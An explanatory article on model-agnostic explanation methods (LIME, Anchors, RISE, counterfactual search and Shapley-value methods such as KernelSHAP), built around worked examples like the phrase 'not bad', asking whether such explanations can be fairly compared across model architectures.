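# Model-agnostic explanations and whether they can be compared across model architectures

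## What is a model-agnostic explanation, and why was it expected to make models comparable?

A model-agnostic explanation describes what drove a machine-learning model's predictions, based only on the inputs an analyst gives the model and the outputs it returns. The analyst needs no access to the model's code, weights or intermediate calculations. Researchers developed techniques for producing these explanations because many accurate models have too many parts for anyone to read, and because a technique that ignores the parts can run on any kind of model. That generality also raised the hope that people choosing between models could compare their explanations to see how the models differ.

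In this field, a model is a trained function that takes an input, such as a patient's record or a photograph, and returns a prediction. Its architecture is the kind of internal structure it uses to compute that prediction. A linear model multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Convolutional networks scan an image with small learned filters. Transformers, the design behind current language models, process each word of a text using information from other words in it. Two models with different architectures can give nearly the same predictions without sharing any internal parts.

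A feature is a part of the input to which the explanation assigns a role, such as a column in a table, a word, or a patch of an image. The score is the single number being explained. For a classifier, it is usually the probability p of one class or the log-odds of that class, ln(p / (1 − p)). The choice matters because equal steps in probability can be unequal in log-odds. Going from 50% to 59% and going from 90% to 99% both add 9 percentage points, but the second step is more than six times as large in log-odds (2.40 against 0.36).

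Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, began with the example of a passenger on the Titanic. Their model estimated this passenger's chance of survival at 67%, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Being female raised the estimate, travelling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly. An attribution expresses these effects as numbers, one for each feature, showing how much that feature contributed to the estimate.

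The Titanic example is a local explanation because it explains one prediction. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across a whole dataset, for instance which features it relies on most. A feature can matter a lot globally but hardly at all for a particular prediction, or the other way round.

### Four steps that the techniques share

Štrumbelj and Kononenko could read the Titanic contributions directly from the model because it was a naive Bayes classifier, whose formula becomes a simple sum when one takes logarithms. Most models can't be read this way. In *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation*, Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues (2019) showed that the techniques for explaining such models without looking inside them seem unrelated but all go through the four stages in the paper's title.

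*Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) uses an example small enough to work by hand. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1/2 and x₂ = 1/3, the prediction is 4. Given the formula, the contribution of x₁ is its weight times its value, minus the average of that product, which gives 1 − 0 = 1. The same number can be found without seeing the formula, by asking the model for predictions.

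1. Sampling: draw many values of x₁ from its range.
2. Intervention: put each of them into the input in place of 1/2, and leave x₂ at 1/3.
3. Prediction: ask the model for its prediction on every altered input.
4. Aggregation: average the predictions, which gives 3, and subtract that from the original 4.

The answer is again 1. The same procedure for x₂ gives an average of 5 and a contribution of −1, which also matches the formula. The procedure and the formula agree for any additive model, meaning one in which each feature adds its own amount regardless of the other features' values. When features interact, changing them one at a time can miss contributions entirely, and fixing this took more elaborate methods.

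Global techniques go through the same stages. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives the example of permutation importance, which takes a sample of the data, shuffles one column, collects the model's predictions on the shuffled data and measures how much the error has grown. Even techniques that train a second, simpler model to imitate the original fit the scheme. Scholbeck and colleagues treat that training as aggregation because it condenses many predictions into one function.

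A model-agnostic method uses the model only to get predictions. The analyst decides which inputs to draw, how to alter them and how to summarize the resulting predictions, and can make the same decisions for a random forest as for a transformer. This is why the explanations were expected to be comparable across models.

### Methods that look inside

Model-specific methods use a model's internals to explain its output. Some use activations, the numbers that units inside a network produce for a given input. Some use a transformer's attention weights, which govern how much the processing of one word draws on each of the others. Many use gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as some value in the network changes. Grad-CAM is a well-known gradient method for image classifiers. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) describes it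 as making a single backward pass, which carries the gradient for the chosen class to the final convolutional layer, and using the result to coarsely highlight the important regions of the image.

Methods with this kind of access are fast and show what the network has learned, and in some fields they are the norm. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a survey of methods for models that analyse tissue slides, classifies most of the methods it covers as model-specific. But such methods are tied to particular architectures. A random forest has no convolutional layer for Grad-CAM to use, and a transformer has nothing that corresponds to Gini importance, a statistic computed from the splits in a forest's trees. Someone using these methods to compare a forest with a network would have a table of split statistics and a heat map, with no common unit between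 them.

Some writers also call a method model-agnostic if it applies to many architectures, even if it isn't a black-box method. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) calls Integrated Gradients model-agnostic, although the technique collects gradients along a path through the input space. It suits a wide range of neural networks, but a random forest's prediction changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The stricter sense of the term, in which a method uses only inputs and predictions, is therefore the useful one for comparing a forest with a network. An analyst limited to inputs and predictions can still estimate a gradient by getting one prediction with a feature raised by a small amount h and another with it lowered by h, then dividing the difference between the predictions by 2h.

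### The argument for comparability

Comparison was an early argument for general explanation methods. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko described a user who replaces a classifier with a better one of a different type. The old explanation method no longer works, so the user has to spend time learning another. They argued that a general method would avoid this and would also help in comparing "how different models predict the same instance". In their own method, the contributions always add up to the difference between the model's prediction for a case and its expected prediction when none of the case's feature values are known. They thought this normalisation made contributions easier to compare across models. It helps only to a limited extent, because the difference is specific to each model. If one model gives the Titanic passenger 67% and another gives her 90%, the two sets of contributions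 will usually add up to different totals.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made the general case for model-agnostic explanations in a short position paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. The prevailing remedy for opaque models was to use only models simple enough to read, such as small decision trees and lists of rules. They objected mainly that this restricts what a model can do. For example, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative involves a vocabulary too large for a short set of rules, and words like "not" change the effect of their neighbours. If the explanation comes from outside the model, the builder can use whatever model works.

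Separating the explanation from the model also allows the explanation to be adapted to the user. Some users want the evidence for a prediction, while someone debugging a classifier may care more about the evidence against it, or about what the model would have predicted if the input were different. Users also differ widely in how much detail they will tolerate. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which 41 rules were considered overwhelming and another in which a user worked through 29,050 rules.

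They claimed a similar freedom over representation, meaning the features in which the explanation is expressed. Many text models turn words into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that people can't interpret. An analyst working from outside the model can delete whole words and report the effect in words, however the model processes them. O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction to their method, presents this as a benefit of having to alter the input, since the analyst can choose to alter components that make sense to people.

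A designer often has to choose between the model in use and one or more possible replacements. If only some of them are readable, their workings are hard to compare. Even two readable models can be awkward to compare when one consists of rules and the other is a tree. With model-agnostic explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote, the competing models "can be explained using the same techniques and representations".

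Proponents of model-agnostic explanations acknowledged some difficulties. Explanations of single predictions may be inconsistent with one another, because a flexible model can use the same feature differently in different contexts. Some legal or ethical settings may require exact explanations, which could rule out black-box models. Where an interpretable model is just as accurate, it may be the better choice.

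How much accuracy is at stake depends on the task. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measures this by turning explanations back into predictors and scoring them. Its black box reached an AUC of 0.917, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An interpretable model that adds up one smooth curve per feature reached 0.900. Predictors rebuilt from explanations of the black box scored only slightly below the black box. The flexibility argument therefore holds on those datasets, though the accuracy preserved is modest. The test is limited for comparing architectures because the rebuilt predictors only add up feature effects, so an explanation gets no credit for showing how features work in combination.

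### One sentence, two models

The example near the end of the 2016 position paper is about combination. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME, their own technique, to explain two sentiment classifiers' predictions for the sentence "This is not bad." LIME fits a small linear model to a classifier's predictions for altered copies of the input. One classifier was a logistic regression on single words. It has a fixed weight for each word, adds up the weights of the words present, and converts the total, which is a log-odds, into a probability. The other was an LSTM (long short-term memory network) trained on sentence embeddings. An LSTM processes a sequence step by step and carries a running memory forward.

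Both explanations were bar charts of word weights. The demonstration was meant to show that one format could describe what Ribeiro and colleagues called "completely different classifiers". In the LSTM's chart, "not" and "bad" both had positive weights. The researchers explained that only the two words together produced the positive prediction, even though a linear explanation has no term for words acting together.

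The chart doesn't contain enough information to support that reading. Suppose one model gives a score of 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, while another adds 0.5 for each word present. For either model, a linear rule fitted to the four possible cases, counted equally, gives each word a weight of 0.5, so the bars are identical. But when both words are present, deleting "not" lowers the first model's score from 1 to 0 and the second's from 1 to 0.5.

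The experiments from the same year do not show whether explanations can be usefully compared across architectures. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) asked people recruited online to look at explanations of two text classifiers and pick the one that would do better in the real world. The classifier that scored higher on the original test data (94.0% against 88.6%) did worse on a fresh collection of web pages (57.3% against 69.0%), and people were good at spotting this with every explanation method tried. This is evidence that explanations can help people choose a model. But both classifiers were support vector machines, one of them trained on cleaned-up data, and every pair in the simulated version of the test consisted of two random forests. A demonstration paper also titled *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) let users compare explanations of different models,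 including LSTMs, support vector machines and random forests, but it described an interface rather than an experiment.

The 2016 argument establishes only that an analyst can run the same procedure on both models, as long as both accept the altered inputs and return a score. A difference in the output does not necessarily mean that the models differ. The bars may differ because the random draw of altered inputs differed, or because one score was a probability and the other a log-odds. Mistakes in using the software can also change the bars. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* records that reading the obvious entry in a method's output, which was the wrong one, inverted every local model. An analyst who sees different bars for a forest and a transformer has to rule out causes like these before attributing the difference to the models.

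## How can one prediction be explained by changing the input?

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the text "not bad" a score of 0.8, on a scale where 1 means certainly positive. The score falls to 0.3 without "bad", to 0.1 without "not", and to 0.4 when both words are deleted. These four scores completely describe how the classifier responds to deleting words from this text. The main techniques for explaining a single prediction all collect scores for altered inputs in this way. They differ in which alterations they try and how they summarize the scores, so they can explain the same prediction quite differently.

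### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, for models too complicated to summarize as a whole. They reasoned that even such a model may behave almost like a linear one near a single input. LIME looks for that linear model in five steps.

1. Interpretable features: divide the input into parts that a person can recognize. For a text these are its words. For a photograph they are superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels.
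2. Random samples: switch parts on and off at random. LIME draws how many parts to keep, then which ones, and deletes the other words or greys out the other patches.
3. Queries: ask the model for its score on each altered input.
4. Proximity weights: give more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original.
5. Sparse linear fit: find a linear model with only a few nonzero weights that comes as close as possible to the recorded scores.

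The weights of the fitted model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the input, f is the original model, G is a family of simple models and g is one of them. "Argmin" means the g that makes the bracket smallest. The first term, L, measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered inputs z, and z′ is z written as ones and zeros, with a 1 for each part that is still there. The proximity weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. This weight is 1 at x and falls towards 0 with distance, more slowly when σ is larger.

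Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any linear model with more than K nonzero weights, which limits the explanation to K features. Finding the best K features would take too long, so LIME selects K features with lasso, a form of regression that shrinks many weights to zero, and then refits their weights by least squares.

"Not bad" has only two words, so there are four on/off combinations and no need to draw at random. If all four count equally, the best linear fit is

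score ≈ 0.2 + 0.3 × "not" + 0.1 × "bad"

where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Each weight is an average of two effects. Adding "bad" to a text that already contains "not" raises the score by 0.5, but adding it to the empty text lowers the score by 0.3, and the average is +0.1. For "not", the effects are +0.7 and −0.1, which average to +0.3. Someone who saw only the two weights would take "bad" for a mildly positive word.

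*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a general version of this result. If a model responds only when several words all occur, LIME gives each of those words a large positive coefficient and the remaining words small ones. LIME can therefore find the right words without showing how they combine. To test whether LIME finds the right words, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words for both kinds of model. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's prediction. This is modest evidence for using LIME to compare architectures, at least on which features matter.

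### The width of the neighbourhood

Equal weighting corresponds to a very large σ. Suppose a narrower neighbourhood gives a weight of 1/3 to texts missing one word and 1/9 to the empty text. The fit then gives 0.5 to "not" and 0.3 to "bad". As σ shrinks further, these values approach 0.7 and 0.5, which is how much the score drops when each word is deleted from the full text. The width can even change the sign of a word's value for the same model and sentence. If the empty text had scored 0.7 instead of 0.4, "bad" would get −0.05 with equal weighting and +0.225 with the narrower neighbourhood.

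Changing LIME's kernel width, σ, can also change the signs of its coefficients on real data. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, trained a random forest on a German credit dataset with 1,000 cases and 20 features. When they halved σ from the median distance between cases, 20% of the LIME coefficients changed sign. They also tested a function that switches between two formulas depending on the sign of one feature, and LIME gave weight to a feature that the active formula did not use.

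The default widths have little justification. For tabular data, the default is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features (*Beyond Linear Surrogates*, 2025), and *s-LIME* (2022) points out that the 0.75 is not explained. In the *s-LIME* tests, a width of 0.1 made every coefficient zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows mathematically that a coefficient can become zero at particular widths.

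*OptiLIME* (2020) observes that a wider neighbourhood makes explanations more stable but worsens the linear fit. Its proposed remedy is for the analyst to choose a width that balances the two. This is reasonable, but a stable explanation with a decent fit may still describe a larger or smaller neighbourhood than the user intended. *BayLIME* (2020) found no effective way to identify the best setting, and *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) still found no widely accepted criterion.

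There may be no single correct neighbourhood around an input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats locality as a modelling assumption about which altered inputs should stand in for nearby cases. For instance, one weighting of the altered inputs makes the explanation's coefficients equal to Shapley values, which come from a game-theoretic rule for dividing a total among contributors. If an analyst tunes the neighbourhood's width separately for two models, the explanations may cover neighbourhoods of different sizes and could differ for that reason alone.

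### Disagreement between runs

Because LIME draws its samples at random, two runs on the same model and input can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the proximity weights would make the method fairly robust to this noise. But *S-LIME* (2021), which is unrelated to s-LIME, ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 samples per run, and found that only three features consistently appeared in the top five.

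The proximity weights can worsen the instability. *GLIME* (2023) attributes it to small values of σ, which leave most samples with tiny weights, so the fit needs many samples to stabilize. The samples also tend to lie far from the original input, because LIME often removes a large share of the input's parts.

S-LIME keeps adding samples until the choice of features is statistically reliable. *Green LIME* (2025) uses the theory of experimental design to choose the most informative queries, so that fewer are wasted. Both methods reduce noise, but they would not help with "not bad", where the weights were misleading even though the record was already complete.

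### Features that interact

The linear fit for "not bad" predicts 0.6 for the full text, which actually scored 0.8, and it accounts for only 38% of the variation among the four scores. Adding a term for the two words together gives an exact formula:

score = 0.4 − 0.1 × "not" − 0.3 × "bad" + 0.8 × "not" × "bad"

Each word lowers the score by itself, but the two together raise it. A model with only the first three terms has to divide the effect of the fourth, the combination, between the two words.

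In s-LIME's tests on a wine dataset, the linear model accounted for no more than 60% of the variation in the black box's answers. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found that LIME systematically failed to reproduce the black box's prediction even for the input it was explaining. Their method requires the linear model to match that prediction exactly, then chooses the best few features under that condition. Inputs that their explanations treated as equivalent to the original got predictions closer to the original's than inputs that LIME's explanations treated as equivalent. But the extra condition doesn't let the linear model capture the interaction between "not" and "bad". Requiring the equally weighted fit to give exactly 0.8 for "not bad" produces weights of about 0.43 and 0.23, so "bad" still looks positive.

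Other researchers have replaced the linear model. The method in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* fits a nonlinear function using samples from a ball around the input. It had lower error than LIME on naive Bayes, random forest and neural network classifiers. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree-like neural network to imitate the original model. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) proposes reporting the effects of single features separately from the effects of combinations.

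These methods fit better, but their explanations are harder to read, since even ten words form 45 pairs. Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested a simpler safeguard in 2016: measure how well the linear model fits the samples, and show the user the result alongside the weights. A user who saw a fit of 38% next to the bars for "not bad" would at least know to be careful.

### Anchors

A user also can't see from a linear explanation where it stops applying. Ribeiro (2018), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning*, gives the example of an LSTM for which "not" had a positive weight in one sentence. A user who assumed the same of a second sentence would have been wrong. Ribeiro's alternative, Anchors, explains a prediction with an if-then rule. For example, if "not" and "bad" both occur, the prediction is almost always positive, whatever the other words are.

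A rule's precision is the probability that the model makes the same prediction for an altered input that satisfies the rule as it does for the original input. Its coverage is the probability that an altered input satisfies the rule. A rule is an anchor if the original input satisfies it and its precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro set at 95%. The method returns the anchor with the highest coverage among those it finds.

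In the running example, let scores above 0.5 count as positive. The rule "contains 'not'" covers two of the four texts, only one of which is positive, so its precision is 50%. The rule "contains 'not' and 'bad'" covers one text and has a precision of 100%. The anchor is therefore the combination of 'not' and 'bad', which LIME's weights did not show.

Anchors also alters inputs differently from LIME. For text, it usually keeps the sentence readable by replacing words outside the rule with others of the same part of speech, favouring similar words. For tables, it fixes the columns named in the rule and fills in the others from real data. For images, it lays another picture over the patches outside the rule.

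There are too many possible rules to test them all. The search begins with an empty rule, which every input satisfies, and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most promising candidates at each stage. To save queries, it tracks upper and lower confidence limits on each candidate's precision and draws new samples only for rules whose ranking is still in doubt. This sampling stops when the top candidates are clearly ahead or the possible difference is small enough to ignore. Before accepting a rule as an anchor, the search samples until the lower limit on the rule's precision exceeds 95%.

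Ribeiro compared Anchors with LIME in a study of 26 students with some training in machine learning. The students predicted what a model would do with new cases and could answer "I don't know". After one explanation of a model that predicts income from census data, students who saw an anchor made predictions for only 43% of cases, but all of those predictions were right. Students who saw a LIME explanation made predictions for 89% of cases, and 68% of those were right. Across six such comparisons, students made predictions for fewer cases with anchors than with LIME in all six, and a higher share of their predictions were right in four.

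A test with simulated users is more relevant to comparing architectures. Ribeiro explained a logistic regression, an ensemble of 400 boosted trees and a neural network on each of three tabular datasets. Average precision was above 93% for all nine models, but coverage varied. When the models predicted whether people released from prison would be rearrested, the average anchor covered 6.8% of cases for the logistic regression, 4.8% for the trees and 1.1% for the network. The network also had the lowest coverage on the other two datasets. Coverage means the same thing for any architecture, so this suggests that simple rules captured less of the network's behaviour. Part of the gap could come from the search, though, because it isn't guaranteed to find the widest possible rule.

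Anchors are least useful for predictions near the decision boundary. A model placed one person in the high-income group with a probability of only 0.57, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions on a case with twelve features, which nearly repeats the case. Ribeiro recommended LIME for such predictions.

### Heatmaps from hidden regions

A simple approach for images, called occlusion, is to cover one region after another and see how the score changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability a convolutional network gave to the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top label became "tennis ball".

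A common version of the map shows the original score minus the score with the region covered. For "not bad", this gives 0.7 for "not" and 0.5 for "bad", the same values that LIME approaches as its neighbourhood shrinks. The map depends on the size of the square. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tests squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide in an appendix and reports that 35 is a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Occlusion can also miss evidence when other evidence is enough for the same prediction. If a photograph contains two dogs and either is enough for the label, covering one may barely change the score.

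Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random combinations of regions instead. Their estimate of the importance of a pixel λ is

S(λ) ≈ 1 / (N · E[M]) × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

I is the image and f is the class score. Each of the N masks Mᵢ assigns every pixel a value between 0 (black) and 1 (unchanged), and ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask, pixel by pixel. E[M] is the average mask value. The formula weights each masked image's score by how visible pixel λ was, adds up the weighted scores, and divides to get an average. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the result as the mean prediction when the pixel is included, setting aside the partly transparent mask values.

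Masking each pixel independently would allow an enormous number of masks, and small scattered changes can greatly change a classifier's score. RISE therefore draws a coarse 7 × 7 grid, keeps each cell with probability one half, enlarges the grid with smooth transitions and shifts it randomly. In one picture of several sheep, the resulting map showed that a network's evidence for "cow" came from the one black sheep.

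For the text "not bad", RISE's formula gives "not" 0.55 and "bad" 0.45, which are the classifier's average scores when each word is kept. A word the classifier ignored would get 0.4, the average over all four texts, rather than zero. Each model's map therefore has its own baseline, so an analyst who compares raw RISE values from two models could mistake a difference in average scores for a difference in what the models rely on.

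Petsiuk and colleagues evaluated RISE on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. For the deletion score, they removed pixels from the image, most important first, and measured the area under the curve of the falling class probability, so a lower score is better. For the insertion score, they started with a blurred image and restored the most important pixels first, so a higher score is better.

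| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE came first in every column, ahead even of Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals. The comparison with LIME was uneven, however, because RISE used 8,000 masks for ResNet50 and 4,000 for VGG16, while LIME used 1,000 samples. The table also shows why such scores should be compared across models with caution. Insertion scores were better on ResNet50, but all four methods had better deletion scores on VGG16. The results therefore only partly support the statement by Petsiuk and colleagues that the values were better for ResNet50 because it is the better classifier. Some of the differences between models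 may also come from how each network handles blacked-out regions, which it rarely or never saw in training.

### The nearest input with a different outcome

Someone refused a loan may care less about which features mattered than about what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input that leads to a different outcome. The text "not bad" has two equally near counterfactuals, since deleting either word makes the prediction negative.

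*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) turns the search into an optimization problem:

minimize over x′, maximize over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The altered input is x′ and the desired outcome is y′. The first term penalizes missing that outcome, and the second penalizes moving away from the original input x. In practice, the search solves for x′ repeatedly while raising λ, until the prediction is close enough to y′. The suggested distance, d, adds up the absolute changes in all features after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. A change therefore adds less to d in a feature that varies a lot, and the search tends to alter only a few features.

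The nearest input that gives the desired prediction may be impossible. The paper's example is a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam score and their race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. With a plain squared distance, the search for inputs that would give an average grade produced students whose race was 0.3 or −0.4. Another version, in which race was always 0, produced earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4.

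The paper used the Adam optimizer, which needs gradients that a random forest doesn't provide, so an analyst comparing a forest with a network would need a search that uses only predictions. The search can also find different counterfactuals from different random starting points, and the paper suggests offering users several. Different counterfactuals from two models are therefore weak evidence that the models differ, because each model's counterfactual might also work for the other. An analyst can check this by giving both counterfactuals to both models.

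### Choosing between two classifiers

In a 2016 experiment on choosing between models, Ribeiro and colleagues trained two support vector machines to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers removed many such words by hand from the second classifier's training data. That classifier did worse than the first on held-out posts but better on a new set of web pages, 819 for each class.

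The participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. They saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents, with at most six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Some saw LIME explanations, and others saw explanations from a greedy method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The documents were either selected at random or chosen to cover as many important words as possible without repetition. Each of the four combinations of explanation method and document selection had 100 participants. According to Ribeiro's dissertation, the share who chose correctly ranged from 68%, with greedy explanations of random documents, to 89%, with LIME explanations of the chosen set.

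Guessing would have given 50%. The task was fairly easy, though, because the models were of the same type and differed in ways visible in single words. Participants only had to notice that a word like "Posting" was irrelevant, not judge whether a weight of 0.3 meant the same in both models or work out how words combined. If a forest and a transformer relied on the same sensible words in different ways, this kind of inspection might not reveal the difference.

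Every participant also saw explanations of some kind, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of reading the documents. A smaller study by the same researchers tested people before and after they saw explanations. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

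## How do Shapley-value methods divide a prediction among its features?

Shapley-value methods divide the entire gap between the prediction and a starting value among the features. LIME's equally weighted rule for "not bad", by contrast, falls short of the classifier's score for the full text. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method of division in the early 1950s, in cooperative game theory, as a way for players to share what they had earned together.

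### Averaging over every order

With both words deleted, the text scored 0.4, which leaves a difference of 0.4 from the full text's score to divide between them. Suppose an analyst puts the words back one at a time and credits each with the change in the score. The credits depend on which word goes first. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

| Order | Credit to "not" | Credit to "bad" |
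|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.1 |

For any number of features d, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ D∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here D is the set of all features, and S is a subset that leaves out feature i. The value function v(S) gives the score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

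The averages match LIME's equally weighted coefficients, but only because there are two words. If a model scores 1 when three words are all present and 0 otherwise, the equally weighted linear fit gives each word 1/4, while the Shapley value gives each 1/3. LIME's rule for "not bad" starts from 0.2 and misses each of the four scores by 0.2. The Shapley values start from 0.4 and add up to the exact scores for the full and empty texts, but miss the score for each one-word text by 0.4.

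Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, list the four properties, or axioms, that only this rule satisfies:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to v(D) − v(∅), the full score minus the starting value.
- Symmetry: two features get the same contribution if adding either one always has the same effect.
- Null player (or dummy): a feature that never changes the value gets zero.
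- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two models' scores, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions to the two.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) replaces additivity with a property called consistency. If a feature adds at least as much to one model's score as to another's, whichever other features are present, its attribution in the first model must be at least as large. This is a guarantee about two models, but a larger attribution doesn't show that the feature adds more in every context. The paper also treats symmetry as redundant, but it is still needed, because always putting "not" back first satisfies the other properties and gives attributions of −0.1 and 0.5.

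### What does a model predict without a feature?

An analyst can delete a word, but most models of tabular data won't run with a column missing. The analyst therefore has to choose a value function that fills the gap. There are three common choices:

- Fixed reference: v(S) = f(x_S, r_S̄)
- Marginal, or interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_S̄) ]
- Conditional, or observational: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

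S̄ is the set of features outside S, r is a chosen reference input, and X is a case drawn at random from the reference data. The fixed-reference version takes the values of the features in S̄ from r. The marginal version takes them from random cases, drawn without regard to the known features in S, and averages the predictions. The conditional version averages only over cases that match the known features.

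These can produce three different sets of attributions for one prediction. Suppose a model returns 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, using only a column that records smoking. A second column records whether the person buys cigarettes. In the data, the two columns always match and half the people smoke. The attributions for a smoker are as follows.

| Value function | Starting value | Smokes | Buys cigarettes |
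|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference (smokes: no, buys: no) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The conditional version gives credit to a column that the model never uses, because knowing that someone buys cigarettes is enough to predict the model's output.

The marginal version reduces to the fixed-reference version when the reference data consist of a single case. For a linear model, the two also agree if r holds the average of each feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the marginal and conditional versions agree when the features are independent. For a linear model with independent features and an average reference, all three therefore give feature i its weight times (xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]).

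Two studies that report "SHAP values" may have calculated different quantities, because the name doesn't specify whether it means the conditional or marginal version. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the name, defined SHAP values with the conditional version, then suggested assuming independent features to make the calculation practical, which turns it into the marginal version. The conditional distributions are usually unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out, so an analyst has to estimate them with further modelling.

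### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's model-agnostic method, KernelSHAP, finds Shapley values by fitting a linear model, as LIME does, but with different weights. It chooses coefficients β to minimize

Σ over S with 0 < |S| < d of w(|S|) · [ v(S) − β₀ − Σ over i in S of βᵢ ]²

where w(s) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

and C(d, s) is the number of subsets of size s. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, because the formula divides by zero there. The fit therefore has to be exact at both, which gives two constraints:

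- β₀ = v(∅)
- β₁ + … + β_d = v(D) − v(∅)

Software can impose these constraints directly or replace the infinite weights with a large number, such as the 10⁶ mentioned in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024).

With ten features, a subset of one feature has a weight of 0.1, a subset of five has a weight of about 0.0014, and a subset of nine has a weight of 0.1 again. LIME's weights instead keep falling as more of the input is removed.

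The solution is the Shapley value for the following reason.

1. Take any two features i and k, and move a little credit from one coefficient to the other. The total stays the same, so the constraints still hold, and the fit changes only for subsets that contain exactly one of the two.
2. At the best fit, such a move can't reduce the error. Setting the derivative to zero makes βᵢ − βₖ a weighted average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {k}), where T runs over the subsets that contain neither feature. The weights w make every size of T count equally in this average, and every T of the same size count equally.
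3. Subtracting the Shapley formula for k from the one for i gives exactly the same average.
4. The coefficients therefore differ from one another by the same amounts as the Shapley values do. Both also add up to v(D) − v(∅), so they must be equal.

For "not bad", T can only be the empty set. The difference between the coefficients is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and their total is 0.4, so they are again 0.3 and 0.1.

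*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) traces KernelSHAP's regression to earlier work on approximating cooperative games. Because d features have 2ᵈ subsets, KernelSHAP in practice fits the regression to a random sample of them.

### TreeSHAP

KernelSHAP needs only a model's predictions, whereas TreeSHAP uses the splits inside decision trees. TreeSHAP is therefore much faster for forests and boosted trees, but it doesn't work on neural networks, so it isn't model-agnostic.

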